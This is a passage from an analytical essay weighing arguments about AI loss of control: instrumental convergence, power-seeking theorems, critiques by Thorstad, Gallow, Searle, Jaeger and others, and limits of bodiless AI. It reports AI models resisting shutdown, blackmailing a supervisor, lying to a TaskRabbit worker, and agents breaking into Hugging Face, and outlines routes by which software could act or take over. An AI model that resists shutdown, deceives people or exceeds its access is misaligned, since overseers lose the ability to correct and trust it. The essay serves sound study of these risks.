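Carlsmith's condition of advanced capability does not assume that intelligence falls on a single scale. A system only needs to outperform people at some tasks that matter for power, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. He says that this does not require human-level AI or superintelligence. He accepts that intelligence has many dimensions but thinks one thing can still be more intelligent than another, just as a mansion can be a better house than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's lopsided machines could therefore be APS systems if their strengths included tasks that matter for power.

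Agentic planning is a stronger assumption about how a system works. Carlsmith models it on the thinking involved in planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it. A machine qualifies if it is close enough to a planner that treating it as one predicts its behaviour, even if it doesn't think as people do. Its objectives need not be simple, constant or long-term, and it need not plan all the time or maximize anything. The Go program AlphaGo is a planner by this standard, but a thermostat isn't. Neither is a language model that writes a business plan on request, because it does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

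AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. A strategically aware planner could predict the results of resisting its own shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could, and would use that knowledge when planning. Requiring strategic awareness therefore brings back much of the breadth that people associate with general intelligence. Müller and Cannon would ask why a system with such a broad view would not also question its objectives. Carlsmith's argument is compatible with some systems doing so, as long as others do not, or do not change for the better.

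The three properties do not include consciousness, although some philosophers think that real planning requires experience or a body. Carlsmith himself names confusion over concepts such as agency and objectives as one of the most likely ways for an argument like his to mislead.

### Means that serve almost any end

Premises 3 and 4 depend on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in 2008, and Bostrom in 2012. Bostrom's list consists of self-preservation, goal preservation (which kept the paperclip maximiser from changing its goal), cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Bales and colleagues give the example of a system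 whose only goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers.

Bostrom argued that because these things would be useful to most agents, many agents will pursue them. The philosopher Gallow rejects that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might fail anyway. It is easy to show that power is useful, and on some definitions of power it is true by definition. It is harder to show that AI systems will value power more than what they must give up to get it, which a forecast that they will seek power requires.

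Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that even this harder claim is too weak to support Carlsmith's conclusion. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. People have many goals, and some restrain the others. Premise 5 therefore requires systems that want power so much, or care about people so little, that they would accept disempowering humanity to get it.

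### A theorem about options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized instrumental convergence in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a numerical reward to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

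Suppose, for example, that an agent can either let people switch it off permanently or keep running. If it keeps running, it can settle into one of three permanent occupations: tending a garden, sorting a library or calculating digits of π. The agent is patient and cares only about where it ends up. The four outcomes are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to it, but an observer doesn't know which outcome has which value.

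There are 24 ways to match the four values to the four outcomes. In 6 of them shutdown is worth 10, so the agent accepts it. In the other 18, something else is worth 10, so the agent keeps running. If all 24 are equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown in three cases out of four. With 99 occupations to choose from, it would avoid shutdown in 99 cases out of 100. The agent attaches no special value to survival. It usually avoids shutdown because shutdown is a single outcome, while continuing to run can lead to any of several.

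Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V_R^*(s)-R(s)\right]$$

where the symbols have these meanings:

- $R$ is a reward function, and $R(s)$ is the reward for the state where the agent already is. The formula subtracts it because the agent can no longer affect it.
- $V_R^*(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect in total if it starts from $s$.
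- $\gamma$ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step later counts for $\gamma$ times as much. The fraction containing $\gamma$ keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

In other words, a state gives an agent power to the extent that the agent could do well from there whatever it wanted. If the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others, the power of the "off" state is 1/2, the average of one random draw. The power of the state from which the agent chooses among three occupations is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (This 3/4 is an amount of reward. It happens to equal the probability in the earlier example.)

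The theorems extend this kind of counting to much larger environments. Of all the ways to rearrange any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour avoiding a given dead end as favour staying in it, provided that the agent is patient and has somewhere else to go. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the scoring rule with arbitrary ones. Death leads to one final screen while survival leaves thousands of possibilities open, so most scoring rules reward staying alive.

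Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this result covers only optimal policies in finite models, and that real systems are rarely optimal. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

Later work relaxed some of these conditions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the results that followed. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) covered a broad class of decision-makers that designers could redirect from one goal to another, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) covered goals that an agent might learn in training. These theorems still describe tendencies across a range of possible goals, so they imply nothing about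 any particular agent. *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has since argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

### Whether the count predicts anything

The figure of three in four depends on each outcome being equally likely to be the agent's favourite. But developers train systems for a purpose. If training made shutdown on request the agent's favourite outcome nine times in ten, the agent would avoid shutdown only one time in ten, even with the same three occupations available.

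Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this point against Krakovna and Kramar. They assume, roughly, that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so its training puts no limits on what it will value in states it has never visited. Thorstad asks the reader to imagine finding someone's pet albino snake unattended. The reader could steal it, kill it or frighten children with it, but these options do not make walking away much less likely. People learn about theft in general, and Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features of situations, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

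This is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't show that systems learn the right general lesson. Thorstad's other paper describes some that didn't. Engineers rewarded one agent for seeing fewer tomato plants that needed water, and it put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. The exchange is good evidence that the model knew the right answer, but weaker evidence about what a capable agent would do, since a system can understand morality without being motivated by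 it.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that if seeking power often helps a system earn reward, punishing the cases people notice during training could teach the system to seek power discreetly.

Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts outcomes. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the small example, suppose Dreamland has nine states and the agent can settle in any one of them. Nine of the twelve possible outcomes are now in Dreamland, so the count predicts that the agent will go there three times out of four. If this prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. It may instead be wrong because a sensible agent would value nine such similar states alike, but in that case the number of outcomes is not a good guide to behaviour.

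A defender can answer that the real world is not divided up so arbitrarily. A system that is off can do almost nothing that anyone might want done, from fetching coffee to proving theorems, and adding sheep to the off state does not change that. This answer seems right, but it depends on assumptions about which goals AI systems are likely to have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such assumptions.

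### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

Gallow takes the opposite approach. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires drawn at random, and finds that much of Bostrom's list still doesn't follow. In a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. With more acts available, some can be likelier than others, but each has a guaranteed minimum chance of being picked. That minimum is 25 per cent with three acts and 12.5 per cent with four, and it halves with each further act.

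Gallow finds that Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more choices later. But he finds no general bias towards survival, acquiring resources or self-improvement, and concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

The bias towards more choices agrees with the small example, in which continuing to run leads to a further decision. But Gallow points out that an agent with this bias might accept a serious risk of destruction for a chance at a future with far more decisions in it, so the bias is not towards survival. He also allows Sia to care about how things happen, not only how they end. If she wants to calculate digits of π, she might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to seize humanity's atoms. If her only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible,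 stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery.

His results about single choices weaken Bostrom's argument less than they might seem to, because resources are useful for what an agent can do with them later, and a single choice leaves no later choices in which to use them. For sequences of choices, which are the relevant case, he finds a bias in roughly the direction Bostrom expected, though a weaker and vaguer one. Bales and colleagues also note that assuming that desires are random may mislead critics as much as defenders, because human intentions, training data and technical limits will probably constrain the goals that AI systems acquire.

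*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends what it calls a kernel of truth in instrumental convergence. Power is a convergent aim on several formal definitions, but this is more likely to predict the behavior of agents that could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. One possible reason is that a little extra power may not be worth a fight with people who can resist, while total power would end their resistance. If so, the thesis is least reliable for the weak systems that researchers can safely study.

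### Zador and LeCun on the drive to dominate

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Humans and other social animals evolved that drive because ancestors who won contests for food, mates and rank left more descendants. Machines did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun concluded that, however intelligent machines become, they will not want to rule unless someone builds that wish into them. Turner and colleagues cite the two among those who suspect that the worry comes from seeing AI systems as human.

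Carlsmith's argument does not assume that machines will enjoy power or resent obedience, though the objection does succeed against anyone who expects them to. The coffee-fetching robot in Russell's example has no fear of death and avoids shutdown only because it can't deliver the coffee while it is off. The agent in the four-outcome example likewise has no drive to survive, and Turner and colleagues trace its behaviour to how its options are arranged.

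Zador and LeCun's point still partly holds, though, because a drive for power leads to different behaviour than seeking power as a means. An ambitious person seeks power in one job after another, whereas a system that values power only as a means has a reason to seek it only while it has an unfinished task, and only when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. A robot that has delivered the coffee has no further reason to stay switched on. Seeking power as a means is therefore a more serious concern in systems with large, open-ended objectives than in systems that do one short job and stop.

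*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* raises a related doubt about language models. Stories about instrumental convergence usually feature an agent with one overriding goal that determines all its other behavior. A language model selects its answers partly at random from the more plausible continuations of a conversation, guided by the context. If the model has no lasting goal, it has no reason to seek power as a means to one. However, a model working as an agent on a long task has at least the goal in its instructions, and researchers have tested what happens when shutdown would prevent such a model from finishing.

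### Experiments on shutdown

The best-known test appeared in 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 4. As Thorstad describes it, researchers gave the model fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor was planning to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic then put models from several developers into situations of this kind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's report as study material. According to the excerpt, models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. At the time, before the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, Anthropic knew of no such case in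 real use.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad calls the most comprehensive assessment so far. They asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, which the models requested one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that its next request would trigger its shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

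Changes to the instructions made a large difference:

| Instruction about shutdown | GPT-5 | o3 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user tells the model to comply | 0% | 2% | 72% |
| The user adds that this holds even if it interrupts the task | – | – | 67% |
| The user gives shutdown priority over literally any other instruction | – | – | 2% |

In a follow-up with three leading models, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, strengthened the instructions further. Resistance disappeared when they explained that the models could comply by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was happening because a more capable system was going to replace them.

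### Three readings of the results

On one reading, the models were pursuing a goal and avoided shutdown because it would have kept them from finishing their set of problems, as instrumental convergence predicts. Anthropic's report, as reproduced in the study of language, similarly attributes the blackmail to strategic reasoning rather than confusion. The models stopped resisting when they were told that a better system would replace them. This counts against a drive to survive, which should have made them resist more. It fits the pursuit of a task better, because a model might expect a more capable replacement to finish the work.

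Another reading is that the instructions were unclear. The models had a job to do, and nobody had told them whether the shutdown message took priority. Thorstad finds the original results unsurprising for this reason. He compares the models to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. GPT-5 similarly kept working until the user asked it to allow the shutdown. A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley seems to show that many agents will try to prevent shutdown because they expect to achieve more by continuing. Thorstad thinks it describes only what such agents prefer before anyone asks them to stop. An agent that cares what people want will take the request into account, and may also see it as a sign that continuing would be dangerous.

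Ambiguity explains the results for GPT-5 and o3 well, but not those for Grok 4, which still resisted in two-thirds of cases after the user had made clear that shutdown mattered more than the task. Thorstad treats Grok 4 as an exception among the thirteen models, and adds that one study of a harmless task can't show much about catastrophes. Both points are reasonable, but an operator would not be reassured by a system that stops reliably only when told to in the strongest possible terms, whatever the reason.

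A third reading of the blackmail test is that the model was playing a part. The scenario resembles a thriller, with a secret affair, a deadline and an AI about to be switched off. A system that produces plausible continuations might produce the blackmail because that is how such a story would go. This reading fits the account of language models in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. If it is right, the test is a poor guide to behaviour in an ordinary office. The reading is less comforting if the model has real access to email, because the supervisor would still receive the threat.

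All three readings may be partly right, but none of the experiments directly tested Carlsmith's central premises. The experiments show that some models act to keep running in some conditions, and that clear instructions usually stop them. A system that gathered money or influence over months for a task nobody thought dangerous would be much better evidence for premise 4.

### Planning and the meaning of "intelligence"

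Attempts to remove an agent's incentive to resist shutdown show how closely that incentive is tied to planning. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button made the game last longer. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, since a longer game allows more coins. Theirs learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect as many coins as possible in either. Such an agent has no reason to prolong its own operation, but Thorstad points out that it collects fewer coins than it could. If a long game is worth 10 coins and a short one 2, an agent that picks each half the time averages 6, which is 4 fewer than if it always picked the long game. Seeing that more time allows more achievement makes a planner useful, but it also gives the planner a reason to avoid shutdown.

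Carlsmith's argument depends on AI systems planning in pursuit of goals. It doesn't depend on intelligence having a single scale, or on the systems having humanlike minds, unless planning itself requires such a mind. If developers built only systems that answered questions or did narrow jobs without pursuing objectives, as Drexler recommends, those systems might be superhuman at science and still have no reason to seek power.

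Whether this makes the argument depend on an assumption about intelligence is partly a matter of definition. Russell calls a thing intelligent if its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, which makes the pursuit of goals part of intelligence, as does Yudkowsky and Soares's idea of steering. On definitions like these, any highly intelligent system already meets much of Carlsmith's planning condition. Carlsmith treats agency separately from intelligence, and Gallow asks why a machine could not play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting anything. If intelligence is instead the ability to understand and predict, a system could have a great deal of it and never act on a plan of its own. To accept every forecast of rising intelligence and still reject Carlsmith's conclusion, a critic who holds this view must show that people will not turn intelligent systems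 into planners.

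## Whether loss of control requires consciousness, understanding or a body

People can turn computers into planners only if computers are able to plan, and some critics deny that a machine could ever really plan, want or act. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collects the usual objections to worries about AI, among them that AI can't be conscious and that it can't hurt anyone because it has no body. Objections of this kind tend to run four claims together:

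- A system without experience has no goals or motives.
- A system without understanding can't be competent at a wide range of tasks.
- Only a living body that maintains itself can be an agent.
- A system without a body can't affect the physical world.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. Someone might think that computers will never feel anything but will still do every office job better than people. The claims also relate to different premises. If having goals requires experience or life, a machine would have no reason to work against people. If competence requires understanding, a machine wouldn't be skilled enough to succeed. If acting requires a body, a machine without one couldn't use its skills.

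### Motives without experience

Searle put the claim about experience most directly in *What Your Computer Can't Know*, his October 2014 review of Bostrom's book on superintelligence in The New York Review of Books. He argued that if people fear a machine that is out to destroy them, its malice has to be real, and real malice requires consciousness. He didn't think consciousness mattered for flying an aircraft or winning at chess. He also found it easy to imagine a person programming robots to kill everyone in sight, but he thought the robots couldn't set out to do it on their own, because they have no beliefs or desires. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 post from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, quotes the main passages.

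People can find out whether a machine's hostile behaviour persists without settling whether the machine feels anything. Real malice matters in human affairs because it makes people persist. A man who hates his neighbour will try again if his first plan fails, while an actor playing such a man stops when the scene ends. If a computer's hostility were only an act, it might stop just as easily.

In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström replies to Searle, who accepted that a program could in principle duplicate the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström argues from this that if the person with that brain could come to want humanity gone, the program could enter a state that leads to the same actions. He calls this state a z-desire, with "z" for zombie, and thinks chess programs already have them. A program that adjusts its play by competing against itself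 may come to favour positions with both rooks on the same file, although no programmer told it to. It will then manoeuvre to get them there, and knowing that it only z-wants this doesn't help its opponent.

For questions about control, a system's "goal" can mean whatever outcome it reliably brings about, even when people put obstacles in its way. An observer can test for a goal by blocking one route and watching whether the system finds another. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, similarly replies that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour and that its inner life is irrelevant.

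Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is "noncommittal regarding qualia", so it leaves open whether a superintelligence would have conscious experiences. His reason, which Müller and Cannon quote, was that "our primary focus here is on the causal antecedents and consequences of superintelligence". He accepted that consciousness might matter greatly for moral questions. In an endnote, he disagreed with Searle about whether a machine's thoughts could truly be about anything, but added that the question seemed irrelevant to his book.

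Harm doesn't require malice either. Russell, in a reply to critics that MIRI reproduces, says that the main concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". If a system's objective depends on only some of the things it can change, it will often push the others to extremes for a small gain in the objective. For example, a driving program designed only to minimise travel time would accelerate and brake as hard as the car allowed, because its objective didn't include the passengers' comfort.

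A definition of goals by results is loose, since it also covers a thermostat. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, the technology writer Venkatesh Rao complains that people use the word "intention" for both thermostats and imagined godlike machines without showing that the two have anything in common. "Hyperanthropomorphism" is his word for the habit of crediting machines with "super" versions of human traits, such as superintelligence. He accepts that drones can kill and that trading algorithms can lose billions, but regards these as ordinary engineering risks. He thinks a special fear of AI makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine and its experience is in some way greater than ours.

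Rao argues that people who fear AI skip the first condition. A child learns to distinguish itself from its surroundings because it has a body in a world with a definite structure. A model such as GPT-3, trained on internet text, has only what he calls a junk-heap of recorded sensations and strings of words. He allows that a robot might have experience, and even that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

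His best point, which doesn't depend on experience, is a warning against inferring general intelligence from a single trend, such as the number of moves a program looks ahead. By that measure, a printed bus timetable would count as highly intelligent. This supports the doubts about measuring intelligence on a single scale. His first condition is much less convincing. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* objected that experience has very little to do with the fears he was attacking. Another reader asked whether he thought that nobody would build capable AI with robot bodies, that such AI wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it couldn't.

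Rao answered that any AI with a full experience of the world would also have properties that ordinary engineering could manage. He compared dealing with it to "aligning" with sharks, or with the virus that causes COVID-19. The virus is an awkward example for him because it presumably has no conscious experience, yet it killed millions of people despite governments' efforts to stop it. Rao also counts nuclear weapons that could end the world among the normal risks of technology, so what he calls a normal risk can still be enormous.

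If a "motive" has to be felt, Searle may be right that computers have none. That would refute the prediction that machines will rebel out of resentment, but few serious writers predict this. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that AIs will be offended by unpaid work, even though the idea would help their case.

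### Competence without understanding

A lack of understanding would be a more serious obstacle, because it would limit what machines can do. A system that had learned which words tend to follow one another, without grasping what they refer to, might do well in familiar conditions and fail in new ones. People trying to stop a system constantly create new conditions by changing passwords, laying false trails or becoming suspicious. If machines do lack understanding, every argument that relies on AI outwitting people is weaker.

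Searle's Chinese room doesn't support the claim that loss of control requires understanding. In his 1990 Scientific American account, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rule book to answer questions in Chinese, and the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If Searle is right that this is possible, a machine could also outwit its operators without understanding anything.

Other critics do predict a limit on performance. In a post that MIRI quotes, the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it unlikely that more computing power would produce machines that understand the world. He pointed out that winged aircraft had existed for over a century before anyone could make one land on a branch, which took new mathematics as well as faster computers. He added that people would be lucky to have AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years.

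In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) lists seven components of general intelligence and thinks algorithms can manage only reasoning, problem-solving and some kinds of learning. He thinks they can't use common sense, set and adjust their own goals, cope with ambiguity or create new ways of representing what they know, because a program manipulates symbols according to rules and has no connection to what the symbols stand for.

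Results from 2026 count against a strict version of the claim that AI lacks the understanding needed for tasks like persuasion and hacking. AI outdid champion debaters in the persuasion experiments, where it had to answer whatever objections strangers typed, and Claude Mythos Preview sometimes got all the way through the simulated company network. Either such systems understand enough for these tasks or the tasks require less understanding than critics supposed, and an attack would do a network's owner the same harm in both cases.

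A weaker version of the claim fits the evidence better. Perhaps a system with poor understanding can do a great deal, but unreliably, especially when someone is working against it. Models still make mistakes that few people would make, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

An unreliable system is much safer if people notice its failed attempts and act on them. Suppose a system has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each attempt, independent of the others. If it can try ten times, it has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If operators shut it down after its first failure, the chance stays at 30 per cent.

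A claim that an AI doesn't really understand can't reassure anyone about control if it implies nothing about the AI's performance. Critics can always make such a claim, even about a system that succeeds. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a similar case in art. Some people used to believe that computers could never draw pictures that a fairly knowledgeable audience would take for human work. After computers drew such pictures, the belief that they aren't true art survived, because it implies nothing about how anyone will react to them.

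### Whether an agent has to be alive

Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, mainly objects that algorithms aren't agents. He bases this on three differences between organisms and computers.

Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell builds proteins and membranes that maintain the conditions in which it can build more. A cell that stops doing this dies, so some things are good for it and others are bad. On Jaeger's account, staying alive is a goal that nobody gave the cell. An algorithm, by contrast, can sit on a disk for years and then run exactly as before. It has nothing at stake, and its goals come from the people who build and use it.

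Organisms also have no division between software and hardware, because the processes that read a cell's genetic code build the cell. Computer engineers keep software and hardware separate, so a program can sense or move things only through equipment that someone supplies.

The remaining difference Jaeger draws is between small and large worlds. In the small world of an algorithm, every problem has a starting state, a target and a finite set of possible steps between them. Organisms live in a large world, where they first have to work out what the problem is. He thinks no algorithm can do this in general. To search for what is relevant, a program needs a limited set of things to search, but to limit the set it must already know what is relevant. Even bacteria avoid this difficulty, because evolution has equipped them to tell food from poison.

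Jaeger concludes that true general AI is extremely unlikely with present methods, and that an unaligned AI is also extremely unlikely to run free outside its computing environment. He was still defending the contrast between organisms and machines in July 2026 on the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), where he also discussed his case against the idea that people could gradually replace themselves with machine parts. Rao imagines replacing a salamander this way, neuron by neuron, and can find no good reason why its experience must disappear.

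Jaeger may be right that an algorithm's goals always come from outside, but arguments for loss of control don't require it to create its own. The paperclip maximiser, for example, didn't choose its goal. The worry is that people will give a system a goal carelessly, or that training will give it one they didn't intend. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes and can choose among tasks without direct human help, but he denies that they have any inner drive to preserve themselves. This is compatible with the shutdown experiments, because a model can keep itself running simply to finish its maths problems.

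The contrast between large and small worlds leads to predictions that are easier to check. In one sense, a language model's problem is well defined, since it has to produce the next piece of text. But a user who asks it to make a letter less harsh has specified no finite set of steps and no exact end point, and models handle many such requests well. Jaeger could reply that people did the hard part when they wrote the text from which the model learned what is relevant. If so, models should perform worst where nobody has written anything helpful, and they do seem to be strongest on problems with a measurable target.

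Even if AI could solve only well-defined problems, it could still have some dangerous abilities. Jaeger himself says that algorithms outperform people at strategic games and complicated planning. Hacking is often well defined too, because an intruder can usually check whether a password works.

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue from mathematics instead. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. A reviewer who went looking for the best technical book against AI doom, for Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, settled on theirs. Their core argument is short:

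1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it operate inside a computer.
3. So no AI will equal or exceed human intelligence.

Smith says in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule* (2022) that overcoming these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the core argument in their second edition.

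William Rapaport, a computer scientist and colleague of Smith's at Buffalo, thinks Landgrebe and Smith prove less than they claim. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he argues that they show only that a perfect model of the brain is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the second step. Engineers who can't model a brain might still build something that does a brain's work in another way, as aircraft designers did without modelling a bird. Nobody wrote down equations for human conversation before training language models. Landgrebe and Smith's book argues that machines will not master human language or social interaction, and winning someone over in a short written exchange is not mastery of either. But people who gain power don't master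 the societies they rule. They only have to do better than their opponents, and so would a machine.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also thinks life may be essential, but to consciousness rather than intelligence. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he argues against the assumption that the right computations are enough for consciousness. He says that brains constantly predict and regulate the body's state to keep it alive, and that emotions and moods are rooted in this regulation. A computer simulating a brain might not have feelings, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. Seth thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

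If Seth is right, machines could become far more capable while remaining unconscious, so his view is no reason to dismiss loss of control. He thinks unconscious AI can still be harmful, and he is particularly worried about systems that only seem conscious, because people who believe that a machine feels for them may be easier to manipulate.

### How software acts without a body

Jaeger says that, apart from using electricity and taking up space, an algorithm can affect the physical world only by influencing the people who use it or through devices attached to its hardware. He considers this a basic limitation because people have to supply the connections, but they have already supplied a great many.

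Computer networks give the most direct access. A program can log in to a distant machine and copy itself there or alter records. The AI agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 had no bodies. Changes to records have physical effects when people and equipment rely on them. For example, a hospital that can't open its patient files has to postpone operations.

A program with access to a bank account can also rent computers, order materials and pay for deliveries. It usually doesn't need to appear in person, because most sellers never meet their customers.

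A program can also get people to act for it. In a safety test described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit and asked for help with a puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The test showed that a person might do a small job for a machine without knowing it, but researchers were assisting the model, so we can't conclude that it could have managed alone. In the persuasion experiments, AI also got people to give real money to a children's charity.

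Finally, software controls machinery. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant by altering their speed. It was an ordinary program that people had written for the purpose. An AI that gained access to pumps, vehicles, drones or laboratory robots could likewise do physical damage without building its own equipment.

All these routes have safeguards. Banks check identities, some suppliers screen orders for dangerous DNA, hired workers may refuse or call the police, and factories can keep their controls off the internet. The same precautions stop human criminals, so they are not obstacles only for an AI without a body.

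### Dependence on chips, power and repairs

A lasting takeover is much harder without a body. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts. Very few factories make the most advanced chips, and they use printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. People do most of the work of maintaining these supplies. If an AI killed or disabled the people who run the power grid, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AI would stop running.

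Even with unlimited electricity, the hardware would wear out. If a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 35 per cent would be left after ten years and 12 per cent after twenty.

Jaeger thinks that to stop depending on people, an algorithm would have to generate its own hardware, which would take new materials and an entirely different kind of computing. A takeover wouldn't require this, because a system could use robots to run existing factories instead of growing chips the way a cell makes enzymes. But the robots would also have to mine, transport, build and repair, including repairing each other, and no existing robots can do all of this. For now, that is one of the best reasons to doubt that AI could do without people.

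An AI might instead get people to keep working for it. Human rulers depend on others for food and protection, and they stay in power as long as enough people find obeying safer or better paid than refusing. Workers at a power station could in principle switch off an AI that was giving orders to a government, but they would have to agree to act together, and cutting the power might also shut down hospitals and payment systems. If stopping an AI were that difficult and harmful, it would already be out of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

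An AI could cause serious harm without being able to maintain its hardware or survive the consequences. A cyberattack on a power grid, or the release of a dangerous virus by someone the AI had deceived, could do its damage long before any hardware wore out.

An AI that relied on people to maintain it might avoid harming them if it had long-term aims and understood that it needed them, because harming them would defeat those aims. It would have a reason to wait until it could replace them. An AI with a short task, or with a poor understanding of how it gets its electricity, would not have that reason. The need for human labour therefore makes a permanent takeover less likely but does little to prevent a disaster caused by a short-sighted AI.

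### How consciousness could still matter

Arguments for loss of control don't require machines to be conscious, but consciousness could change the risk. A system that suffered might have a reason to avoid its work, whatever goal its developers had given it, which would make the film plot about resentful machines more plausible. Consciousness might also make a system kinder, if it found other creatures' suffering unpleasant. A reader commenting on Rao's essay points out that people imagine superintelligent machines that pursue goals as humans do but lack human empathy. Nobody knows which effect would be stronger. If an unconscious duplicate of a machine would behave identically, as in Häggström's example, learning that the machine was conscious wouldn't help anyone predict its actions.

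People's beliefs about machines may matter sooner. Jaeger quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who compared "counterfeit people" to counterfeit money and thought them at least as serious a crime. Jaeger wants designers to make algorithms easy to tell apart from real agents. Seth also worries that granting rights to systems that merely seem conscious could make those systems harder to control. For example, if a court had to approve every deletion, operators who saw a system copying itself to outside servers might have to wait for a hearing. If the system could own property, it could rent those servers openly. People would then have given up some control by law, even if the system had not felt or planned anything.

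The opposite mistake would be to treat all AI systems as tools when some of them have experiences, which might cause suffering on a vast scale. Lawmakers could protect such systems by forbidding training methods that seem likely to cause pain, while still letting operators shut a system down at once. This is easier with software than with an animal because, as Jaeger says, people can store a program and reload it later with no effect on its performance. They could therefore stop a system they feared without destroying it.

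## What the unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI didn't find out for nine days, and an off switch is useful only to people who know they need it. Both people who warn about loss of control and people who think the warnings are overblown cite the case.

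### The break-in at Hugging Face

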